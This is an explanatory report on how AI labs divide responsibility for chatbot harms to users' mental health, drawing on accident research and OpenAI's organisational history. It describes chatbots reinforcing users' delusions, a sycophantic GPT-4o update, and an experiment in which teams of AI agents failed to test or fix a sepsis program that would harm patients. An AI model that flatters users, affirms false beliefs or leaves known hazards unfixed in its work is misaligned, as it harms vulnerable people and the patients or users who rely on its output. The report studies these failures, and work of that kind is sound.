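# How AI labs divide responsibility for user wellbeing harms across safety and product teams

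## What user wellbeing harms are and which teams could own them

User wellbeing harm is damage to a person's mental health, relationships or judgement from using a chatbot, whether or not they misuse it. Most of the chatbots concerned are general-purpose assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which people use for company and advice as well as for code and homework. The AI labs that build these assistants employ some people to prevent catastrophes and others to catch customers who abuse the product. Neither job covers a user who becomes delusional over weeks of friendly conversation, and it is often unclear who at the lab is responsible for such a case.

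Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help, according to a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Among users with severe psychological distress, the share was almost half.

### The main harms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) groups the most serious cases under suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance.

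When a user is at risk of suicide or self-harm, a chatbot can give them information about methods or miss indirect signs that they are in danger. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* reports one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life.

Psychosis alters a person's thinking, beliefs and perception. Mania brings grandiose ideas, high energy and less need for sleep. A chatbot can make either worse by affirming what the user already half believes. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes what happened to one ChatGPT user. The press often calls such episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. An analysis of delusional users' chat logs found that chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs, including dangerous ones (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional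 Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

Emotional reliance is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other people or ordinary life. OpenAI distinguishes it from healthy engagement by signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

These categories cover acute harms. A chatbot also damages judgement and relationships when it talks someone into unwisely quitting a job or takes one side in every quarrel with their spouse, but OpenAI's figures exclude such cases.

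### How many users show signs of them

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who show signs of each harm in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, a figure that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. Multiplying each share by that figure gives an estimate of how many people show signs of that harm each week.

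| Sign in conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the share of users counts only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added to get a total because some users show signs of more than one risk.

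Rare events are also hard to count, and OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Suppose 560,000 of 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 554,000 users correctly and about 8 million wrongly, so only about one flag in fifteen would be right. OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer real cases, but its post gives no error rates. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its percentages are too high or too low, or by how much, since the detector may also miss users who hide their distress.

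The estimates do not show whether chatbots cause harm. They count all users who write about suicide alike, whether or not they were suicidal before opening the app, and whether the conversation made things worse, made them better or changed nothing. To separate these cases, researchers would have to follow people over time or compare them with similar people who do not use chatbots. The estimates also do not record outcomes, such as how many of the 1.2 million went on to harm themselves. A weekly count is also a poor guide to the yearly total, because the same people may be counted each week or new ones may replace them.

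Clinical evidence has started to appear but leaves the same gap. In *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, Dolan (2026) reported that 61% of the cases researchers classed as AI psychosis at one large medical centre involved patients in their first psychotic episode. This could mean that chatbots are most dangerous to people whose illness is just beginning, or simply that people in a first episode talk to chatbots a lot.

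OpenAI does not appear to have updated its percentages since October 2025. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, but whether it will include new estimates is unknown. OpenAI has warned that its methods will change, so later figures may not be comparable with the current ones.

### The teams that could take the work

Most large labs divide the work relevant to user wellbeing among six kinds of team, whose names vary. Labs seldom publish these teams' targets, so the measures below are the usual ones for each kind of work and will differ between companies.

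| Team | What it does | Usual measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Tests for and guards against catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control of a model | Dangerous capabilities found before release; safeguards that hold under attack |
| Trust and safety ("Safeguards" at Anthropic) | Writes usage rules, detects violations and acts on accounts | Violations caught, quickly and with few mistakes |
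| Model behaviour | Decides how a model should sound and respond, and tests whether it does | Answers that match the written guidelines |
| Post-training | Runs the training after a model's first large training run, which shapes how it answers people | Test scores; how often people prefer the new model's answers |
| Product | Builds and runs the chatbot as a service | Use, retention and revenue |
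| Legal and policy | Interprets the law, handles lawsuits and deals with governments | Compliance, limited liability, good standing with regulators |

The accountable owner of a harm is the one named person or team that must answer for the outcome, even if others do the work. OpenAI's post about its 2025 improvements shows how widely that work can spread. Staff first define the types of harm and write detailed guides to good and bad responses, which is model behaviour work. They then measure the problem in tests and in real conversations, which requires access to user data and some skill at detection. Outside clinicians check the definitions. To reduce the harm, staff do further post-training and change the product, for example by adding reminders to take a break, then measure again. OpenAI does not say in the post which team leads any of this.

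Some of the most effective ways to reduce these harms are in training. On OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 model gave compliant answers 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the test, chose hard cases and graded the answers automatically, so the scores do not measure how the model performs in ordinary use. But they suggest that the people who train a model can greatly change how it responds in these conversations within a few months. Agreeing on which responses to train for is harder. When clinicians rated responses for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

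The product team controls other measures, and safety staff may have to ask for them. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article on the MIT Media Lab's site based on interviews with employees, describes one example. After a study of heavy ChatGPT users produced troubling results in early 2025, OpenAI's safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team for the feature, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had fared. The colleagues' doubts about the study may have been sound, but nobody in the article seems to have been responsible for settling the matter.

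### Why these harms are hard to place

Wellbeing harms often involve no malicious user, but trust and safety teams developed to deal with people who break rules. Their tools find violations, then warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes a different approach to users in distress. OpenAI can revoke access when it detects someone who may be planning violence, but when a user is in distress, its stated aims are to avoid facilitating harm, calm the situation and guide the person towards real-world help. Banning a suicidal user protects nobody else and might cut off a conversation that was helping. A team that counts violations may not even look for such users. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts that OpenAI's investigators were at one time searching for fraud, foreign influence operations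 and child exploitation material rather than distress.

The harm can also build up over many conversations. A filter can block a request for weapon instructions because the danger is visible in a single message, but a delusion may grow through hundreds of mild replies. A reviewer who saw only one of them, such as a reply agreeing that a coincidence is interesting, would find nothing wrong, and pre-release tests that consist of one question and one answer would also miss the pattern. In October 2025, OpenAI treated long conversations as a separate problem and built tests for them from realistic scenarios in which its models were more likely to fail. It reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable on these tests.

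Harm that runs across separate chats is even harder to address, because the model needs some record of what came before. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which add safety-relevant context to a conversation. On GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. Raters gave the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors about the user. Such a system involves both training and product work, and it also raises privacy questions for lawyers because it keeps notes on people's mental state.

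Warmth, patience, agreement and constant availability make a chatbot pleasant, but for a lonely or unwell person they can also feed dependence or confirm a false belief. The clearest case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Defects like this can raise the metrics that post-training and product teams watch. People may prefer the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison, and usage statistics can make someone who talks to the chatbot for five hours every night look satisfied. A lab can't simply train the warmth out, since many of the people who seek support from a chatbot may benefit from it. Someone has to decide how much warmth to keep, and the teams best placed to make the change have reasons to delay it.

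### What the frontier safety frameworks cover

A lab's frontier safety framework is the best public guide to what its frontier safety team must do. It names the catastrophic risks the lab tests for and the safeguards each one calls for. Although user wellbeing harms can be fatal, which might seem to make them a natural fit for that team, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not include users' mental health as a tracked risk in their frameworks. Some of the frameworks include harmful manipulation, but define it in a way that leaves out most of the harms described above.

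The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To count, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. A suicide is irreversible, and OpenAI has measured something close to the risk, but neither suicide nor delusion is a new kind of harm, and the harm occurs one person at a time. The original 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, which the 2025 revision left to OpenAI's usage rules and guidelines for model behaviour. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The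 second version still appears to be the latest public text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, groups the dangers of releasing a model to the public under misuse, where people abuse the model, and misalignment, where the model acts against its developers' intentions.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets Californian and European law. The framework covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples. A chatbot that drifts into agreeing with a delusion fits neither the definition nor the examples, because it has no strategy and is not part of a campaign. OpenAI sets capability levels for the other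 risks but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before. The severe harms in the framework include more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suicides that follow unconnected conversations would probably count as separate incidents and so not be added together to reach the threshold for deaths.

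Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explicitly separates catastrophic risks from other concerns. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic defines catastrophic risk by examples such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. The policy mentions manipulation of users only as part of the evidence about sabotage. A lab might show that its models have no propensity to deceive or manipulate users to help make the case that they will not commit sabotage.

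Google DeepMind came closest to addressing user wellbeing in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, which added a threshold for harmful manipulation to those for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm at scale. The threshold is closer than the others to what happens between a user and a chatbot because it covers influence over the course of a conversation, but it still assumes that someone is misusing the model.

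Labs have a fair reason to keep these frameworks narrow. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest instead of widening to every obligation, and a framework that covered every harm might protect against none of them well. But this leaves wellbeing harms without the formal rules that a framework sets. Under its governance framework, for example, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level until it has added enough safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, but neither of its frameworks sets a similar deployment rule based on the results.

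## Why harms shared among teams go unattended: research on accidents and diffused responsibility

A lab whose safety framework leaves out user wellbeing still employs many people who might notice a problem. Trust and safety staff see flagged accounts, researchers study heavy users, and lawyers read letters from families. Psychologists and accident researchers have spent decades studying cases where many people received a warning and none of them dealt with it. Most of this work concerns strangers, ships, spacecraft and cars, so applying it to an AI lab requires some care.

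### When several people could act

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes the best-known experiment. A student sat alone in a room and talked with other students over an intercom, supposedly about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, stammering for help and choking until his microphone cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The researchers varied how many other people the student thought were listening, and timed how long the student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

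| Bystanders, including the student | Students tested | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander reports before the fit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for the chance that at least one bystander reports, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that one bystander reports and n is the number of bystanders. By the end of the seizure, a victim with five bystanders was about as likely to get help as a victim with one, but the help came later. After 45 seconds, the chance of help was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five. The formula holds only if bystanders decide independently. Teams at one company read the same dashboards and answer to the same executives, so they may well hesitate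 together, which would make the real chance that somebody acts lower than the formula predicts.

Darley and Latané offered three reasons for the delay. Bystanders share the responsibility for helping, they share any blame for doing nothing, and each can assume that somebody else has already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help when the time ran out. Personality tests did not predict who would help, which suggests that a lab can't solve the problem just by hiring more conscientious people.

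Later research confirmed the bystander effect but found limits to it. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by a modest amount, about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, probably because people recognise an obvious emergency faster. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, participants saw a man turn violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with company. When he was large, 44% of those alone and 40% of those with company went to help.

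Victims of public conflicts usually get help from bystanders. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) analysed security footage of 219 such conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down in 91% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds of help by about 10%. The study did not test whether each individual was less likely to act in a crowd, but it does show that a crowd can protect people when the danger is plain and everyone can see how others are reacting. The paper also cites a 2008 reanalysis of older experiments in which bigger groups gave victims a better chance of help even when the bystanders were in separate rooms.

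Staff at an AI lab know their colleagues, which should weaken the diffusion of responsibility, and they have weeks rather than seconds to act. But a user's gradual slide into delusion is harder to recognize than a street fight because each message looks mild, and one team may not know whether another is already working on the problem.

### When many people contribute to the harm

Unlike the students in the seizure experiment, who did nothing to cause the seizure, staff at a lab may have helped to cause a harm, which makes responsibility harder to assign afterwards. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he argued that because many officials contribute in different ways to a government's decisions, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

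We usually hold people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. In a large organisation, people can use each of these conditions as an excuse, and their excuses may all be true. Suppose a lab releases a more flattering model and a user's delusion deepens. The engineer who trained the model was asked to raise its approval ratings and knew nothing about unwell users. The tester had no test for delusions. The product manager relied on the tester, and the executive who approved the launch saw only a summary.

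People commonly respond to a shared harm by blaming either the person in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, finds both unsatisfactory. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" seldom suffers much for it, and people then tend to stop looking for anyone else responsible. If only the organisation is to blame, its members are all equally guilty or all equally excused, whatever each did.

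Thompson's own approach starts by describing the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but possible to name the people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, an AI lab may be unable to say who caused a user's delusion, but it can probably identify who released the model without testing long conversations. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for failures that are common in organisations, because a competent manager should expect them.

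The damage from a shared failure may be far greater than the sum of everyone's mistakes. Thompson therefore recommends appointing named overseers who must watch for weaknesses in the organisation's structure and fix them or recommend changes. If they neglect that job, everyone knows whom to blame, even when the failure itself involved many people. He admits that this involves more people, and he wants new posts rather than extra duties for existing staff. An overseer with no power could become a scapegoat, so Thompson says overseers also need independence and information.

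He criticises the official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for ignoring this kind of detail. Its members chose not to blame individuals and attributed much of the disaster to a "failure of imagination". Their report described information that "was not shared" without identifying who should have shared it, so readers could not tell whose job needed to change.

### How safeguards weaken without a decision to weaken them

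Safety engineers assume people will make mistakes, so they place several barriers between a hazard and the people it could hurt. The psychologist James Reason compared these barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes how the holes in each slice open and close, and harm gets through only when they line up. Some holes are active failures, or mistakes by front-line workers. Others are latent failures, such as poor management decisions or design flaws, which can go unnoticed for years.

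Extra safeguards help much less if they all miss the same cases. Suppose a lab has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous conversations. If the misses are independent, one dangerous conversation in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three examine one message at a time, they will tend to miss the same slowly developing cases, and as many as one in ten could get through.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, read court reports on disasters such as Chernobyl as evidence of a steady drift towards danger under pressure to cut costs, and doubted that major accidents were mainly coincidence. He explains the drift in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997). No set of rules covers every situation, so workers have some freedom in how they do a job. Managers push them towards cheaper methods, and workers themselves look for easier ones, so practice moves over time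 towards the limit of what is safe. If there are several barriers, breaching one has no visible effect, so nobody gets a warning. Whether a shortcut is safe then depends on which shortcuts other people have taken, and eventually an ordinary slip sets off the accident.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to choices about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the crew's working patterns. The people making them were trying to keep costs down in their own departments, and none of them could see how their choices combined. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces this drift towards an accident in a computer simulation. That makes the theory more coherent, but it is not evidence that real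 companies behave this way.

Rasmussen warned that investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule, because everyone bends the rules in ordinary work. Punishing that person leaves the pressure to bend the rules in place, and safety campaigns counter it only while they last. He preferred to make the limits of safe operation explicit and visible to the people working near them. This would be difficult for user wellbeing because someone must first define the limits, and OpenAI's safety frameworks do not.

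The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why people in an organisation fail to notice the drift. Her main case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through rubber seals called O-rings. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find that managers had broken the rules, but she found from the records that NASA had consistently followed its decision procedures.

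Vaughan called what happened at NASA before the *Challenger* accident the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings after a flight, studied it and applied a fix. When the next shuttle returned safely, they came to see some damage as an acceptable risk and judged later damage against this new standard. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA accepted more and more damage until flying with it became routine. Before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying below 53°F. They didn't have enough data to persuade the managers, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

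Vaughan also blamed what she called structural secrecy, which can arise without anyone hiding anything. Work is divided among specialists, and each layer of management receives a shorter account of what the layer below knows. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) summarises her finding as knowledge dispersed into silos and a habit of explaining away unwelcome test results.

An AI lab gets far more false reassurance than NASA did, because millions of conversations end every day without any known harm. NASA's engineers could inspect the seals after each flight, but a lab may not know what happened to a user who closed the app.

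### How labels decided who acted at NASA and General Motors

On 1 February 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and its crew. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and broken a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry 16 days later. Vaughan recounts that engineers had seen the strike on film and asked for satellite pictures of the damage, but managers refused. Foam had hit the shuttle on every previous mission, and managers had already decided, without adequate data, that this strike was a "turnaround" issue, a repair to make after landing, and not a danger to the flight.

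The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), the official inquiry, found that NASA's safety office was in a poor position to challenge the shuttle programme because it depended on the programme for money and staff. The programme's managers were also responsible for cost and schedule. They expected worried engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

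The board's report supports Vaughan's theory, but it isn't independent confirmation. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents.

The General Motors ignition switch defect is a closer parallel to chatbot harms because it hurt people one crash at a time. The switch in several small cars turned too easily, so a knock from the driver's knee or a heavy key ring could shut off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. GM began receiving complaints in the mid-2000s but did not recall the cars until February 2014. Its board hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate the delay.

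Valukas reported in 2014 that engineers had classed the stalls as a matter of customer convenience, not safety, because they thought a driver could still steer a stalled car and did not realise that the airbags would fail. Cost would not have been an acceptable reason to leave a safety defect unrepaired, but the repair of an inconvenience had to be worth its cost. In 2005 engineers closed an inquiry after deciding that none of the possible repairs made business sense.

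A series of committees then discussed the switch. Valukas wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility". Employees called it the "GM nod" when people agreed to a plan in a meeting with no intention of carrying it out. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which later confused investigators trying to work out why newer cars had fewer failures. An expert working for a dead driver's family discovered that the part had changed. A Wisconsin state trooper had linked the switch to the airbag failures in 2007, and GM had his report on file.

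GM paid for this investigation, and Valukas found that its top executives had not known about the defect, a conclusion that a company in trouble might prefer. But the "convenience" label and the abandoned repairs are documented, regardless of how much the executives knew.

At both organisations, the label determined how urgently the problem was treated and whether cost could justify waiting. A lab faces a similar choice. If staff record excessive flattery as a tone problem, they will probably weigh it against user satisfaction, but if they record it as a safety problem, it may be grounds for stopping a launch. The person who first writes up the problem may choose the label with very little information.

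### Naming a safety lead in teams of AI agents

All these investigations looked back at disasters. Testing what would have prevented them is harder, since nobody can run NASA repeatedly with different organisation charts. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment using AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) instead of employees.

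In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a project manager and eight coders, who each built one part. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so more capable models did not reliably make teams safer or less safe.

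Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did discover this. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the models, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes. This is good evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

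The most reliable solution was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to change any file, and to have the project manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, the team also failed to match the single agent when the researchers told every coder to take personal responsibility for safety, or when they required coders to pass their concerns to the project manager.

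These results match Thompson's advice surprisingly well, but there are good reasons not to rely on them heavily. All the agents were Claude models, and two of the authors work at Anthropic. Agents don't worry about promotion or resent a colleague who rewrites their code, so a human safety lead would need enough authority to overcome resistance that the agents never put up. The agents are also trained to stick to their instructions, which may be why they ignored problems outside their own part of the job.

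### How far the findings apply to AI labs

Another Claude model judged whether the agents had noticed and dealt with problems. Srinivasan and colleagues told it how each run had ended before it read the transcripts, but required it to support its judgements with quotations. Human investigators also know the ending, which can make an outcome seem easier to foresee than it was, an error called hindsight bias. The trooper's report, for example, looks decisive now, but in 2007 it was one of a huge number of documents at GM.

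Investigators study organisations that failed. Many companies may have slow committees and badly labelled defects without ever hurting anyone, but few people write long reports about them. Without those companies for comparison, it is hard to say how often these problems lead to harm.

*Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations* reports that accidents in different industries have similar causes, which is a reason to expect some of the same problems at AI labs. However, *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that an accident model's assumptions influence what an analysis finds. Investigators who learned the same theories may keep finding the same causes partly because they look for them.

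Researchers also disagree about whether good organisation can prevent serious accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to recover from a mistake. Adding safeguards can make these systems even more complicated. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts were more hopeful after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people did dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems and rules that let junior staff stop an operation.

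An AI lab doesn't fit neatly into either Perrow's theory or the research on aircraft carriers. Its models behave in ways that are hard to predict, as in Perrow's theory, but there is often time to recover, because a company can withdraw a bad update within days and a user's decline may take weeks. That time is useful only if someone is looking for harm. A carrier's crew knows immediately when a landing goes wrong, while a lab may need months to learn that a user was harmed, if it ever does.

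The loss of a space shuttle also forces an inquiry, because it happens in public. Chatbot harms reach a company one at a time, as complaints, lawsuits or news stories, and each user usually had other troubles that might explain what happened. GM's crashes were similarly hard to interpret, since some also involved speeding, alcohol or unworn seat belts. The company at first linked 13 deaths to its ignition switch, but its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims. GM's problem was still easier, because an engineer can measure the force needed to turn a switch and compare it with the specification, while there is no agreed specification for how warmly a chatbot should talk to a lonely person.

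### What the theories predict about a lab

The theories are most useful if they make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Here is what each would predict for a lab where several teams share responsibility for user wellbeing.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Staff respond more slowly to a warning sent to five teams than to one sent to a named person | Response times are the same however many teams receive the warning |
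| Many hands | After a serious case, each team has a truthful excuse and the review identifies no particular decision | The review names a decision, the person who made it and the alternatives they had |
| Layered defences | Safeguards that check one message at a time all miss the same slowly developing cases | Later safeguards catch most of the cases that earlier ones miss |
| Drift towards the safety boundary | Testing gets shorter when competitors release new models, although the written rules stay the same | Testing time holds steady under commercial pressure |
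| Normalisation of deviance | After each release without a scandal, staff accept a little more of a known problem | Staff hold every new model to the same limit |
| Structural secrecy | Journalists or lawyers are the first to connect evidence that different teams already had | Someone inside the lab connects it first |

OpenAI's months-long delay over break reminders looks like diffusion of responsibility, but it could also have reflected reasonable doubt about a small study. A proper test would compare many warnings, including false alarms, but labs seldom publish the records needed.

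The theories also differ on what happens when a lab adds a second team to review its launches. Reason's model predicts fewer harms if the new team looks for different problems. Perrow would worry about the added complexity, and Darley and Latané's results suggest that each team might relax because the other is there. If the result of the experiment with AI agents applies here, the lab would do better to give one person responsibility for the whole product and the power to change other teams' work.

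## Who has held the work at OpenAI, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who is responsible for user wellbeing as a whole. The names of people responsible for parts of the work come from press interviews, leaked memos, company posts and job listings, and each name is reliable only for the month its source dates from. For the years up to 2025, the fullest account is a New York Times investigation that Khaleej Times reprinted on 30 November 2025. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

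### The dispute over Replika

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI gave outside developers access to its language model. One was the maker of Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, according to Artem Rodichev, then the app's head of AI, and sexual conversations were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal feelings. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled reading these posts.

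Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. She thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some of her colleagues thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. Staff argued about this in memos and on Slack. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

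The ban covered only part of what had worried Krueger. A usage rule suits sexual content, which is fairly easy to define and find, but a lonely person can depend just as heavily on a companion that never writes anything erotic. The rule also applied to other companies' products. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, vulnerable people were talking to OpenAI's own product, and the staff who had studied the problem were researchers with no product of their own to change.

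Krueger later told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She already knew about the deaths when she said this, but she had run her tests and argued with colleagues years before ChatGPT users came to harm.

The subject came up again in 2023, after Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. In long conversations, the Bing chatbot made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. The Replika dispute had ended as a matter of rules for customers, but OpenAI's staff discussed Bing's behavior as a case of "misaligned models" that might manipulate people, which made it a model fault of the kind safety researchers would look for.

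### How the work came to safety systems

OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 2024, four years after the argument about Replika. It did so because of a new voice mode that sighed and paused for breath. Some outside testers told the voice mode "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI safety researchers worked with a team at MIT to analyse survey answers from more than 4,000 users, and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month.

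The researchers found that voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or unwell people may use it more. But the result was awkward for the product team, which counted frequent use as a success. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues asked him why it mattered. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

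Most of the later work on users in distress took place in Safety Systems, a division of OpenAI that Johannes Heidecke led from 2024. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his responsibilities included testing for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). He therefore oversaw both Preparedness, OpenAI's frontier safety team, and the research on users in crisis. OpenAI's written framework set formal rules only for Preparedness.

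Andrea Vallone ran that research. She founded the model policy team, which decides how models should respond in sensitive situations and helps train and test them. During 2025 she led OpenAI's work on how models should answer users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness, as The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports.

Job listings suggest how mental health became part of the team's work. One version of OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* listing placed the job on a "Human-AI Interaction" team that worked on misinformation and on how a model should respond in health contexts. Another version called the team Model Policy and included "mental health contexts" as a focus. The version on OpenAI's own careers site lists the team's main areas as catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety, but the vacancy is for someone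 to write rules on chemical and biological risks. The listings are undated, so their order here is a guess based on the change in the team's name.

In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a more direct warning through a wave of strange emails. The senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to "a few lieutenants" and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails alerted the company to the new behaviour. Neither man is reported to have made one person responsible for it. In April the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, warned that a planned update was too flattering, but OpenAI released it.

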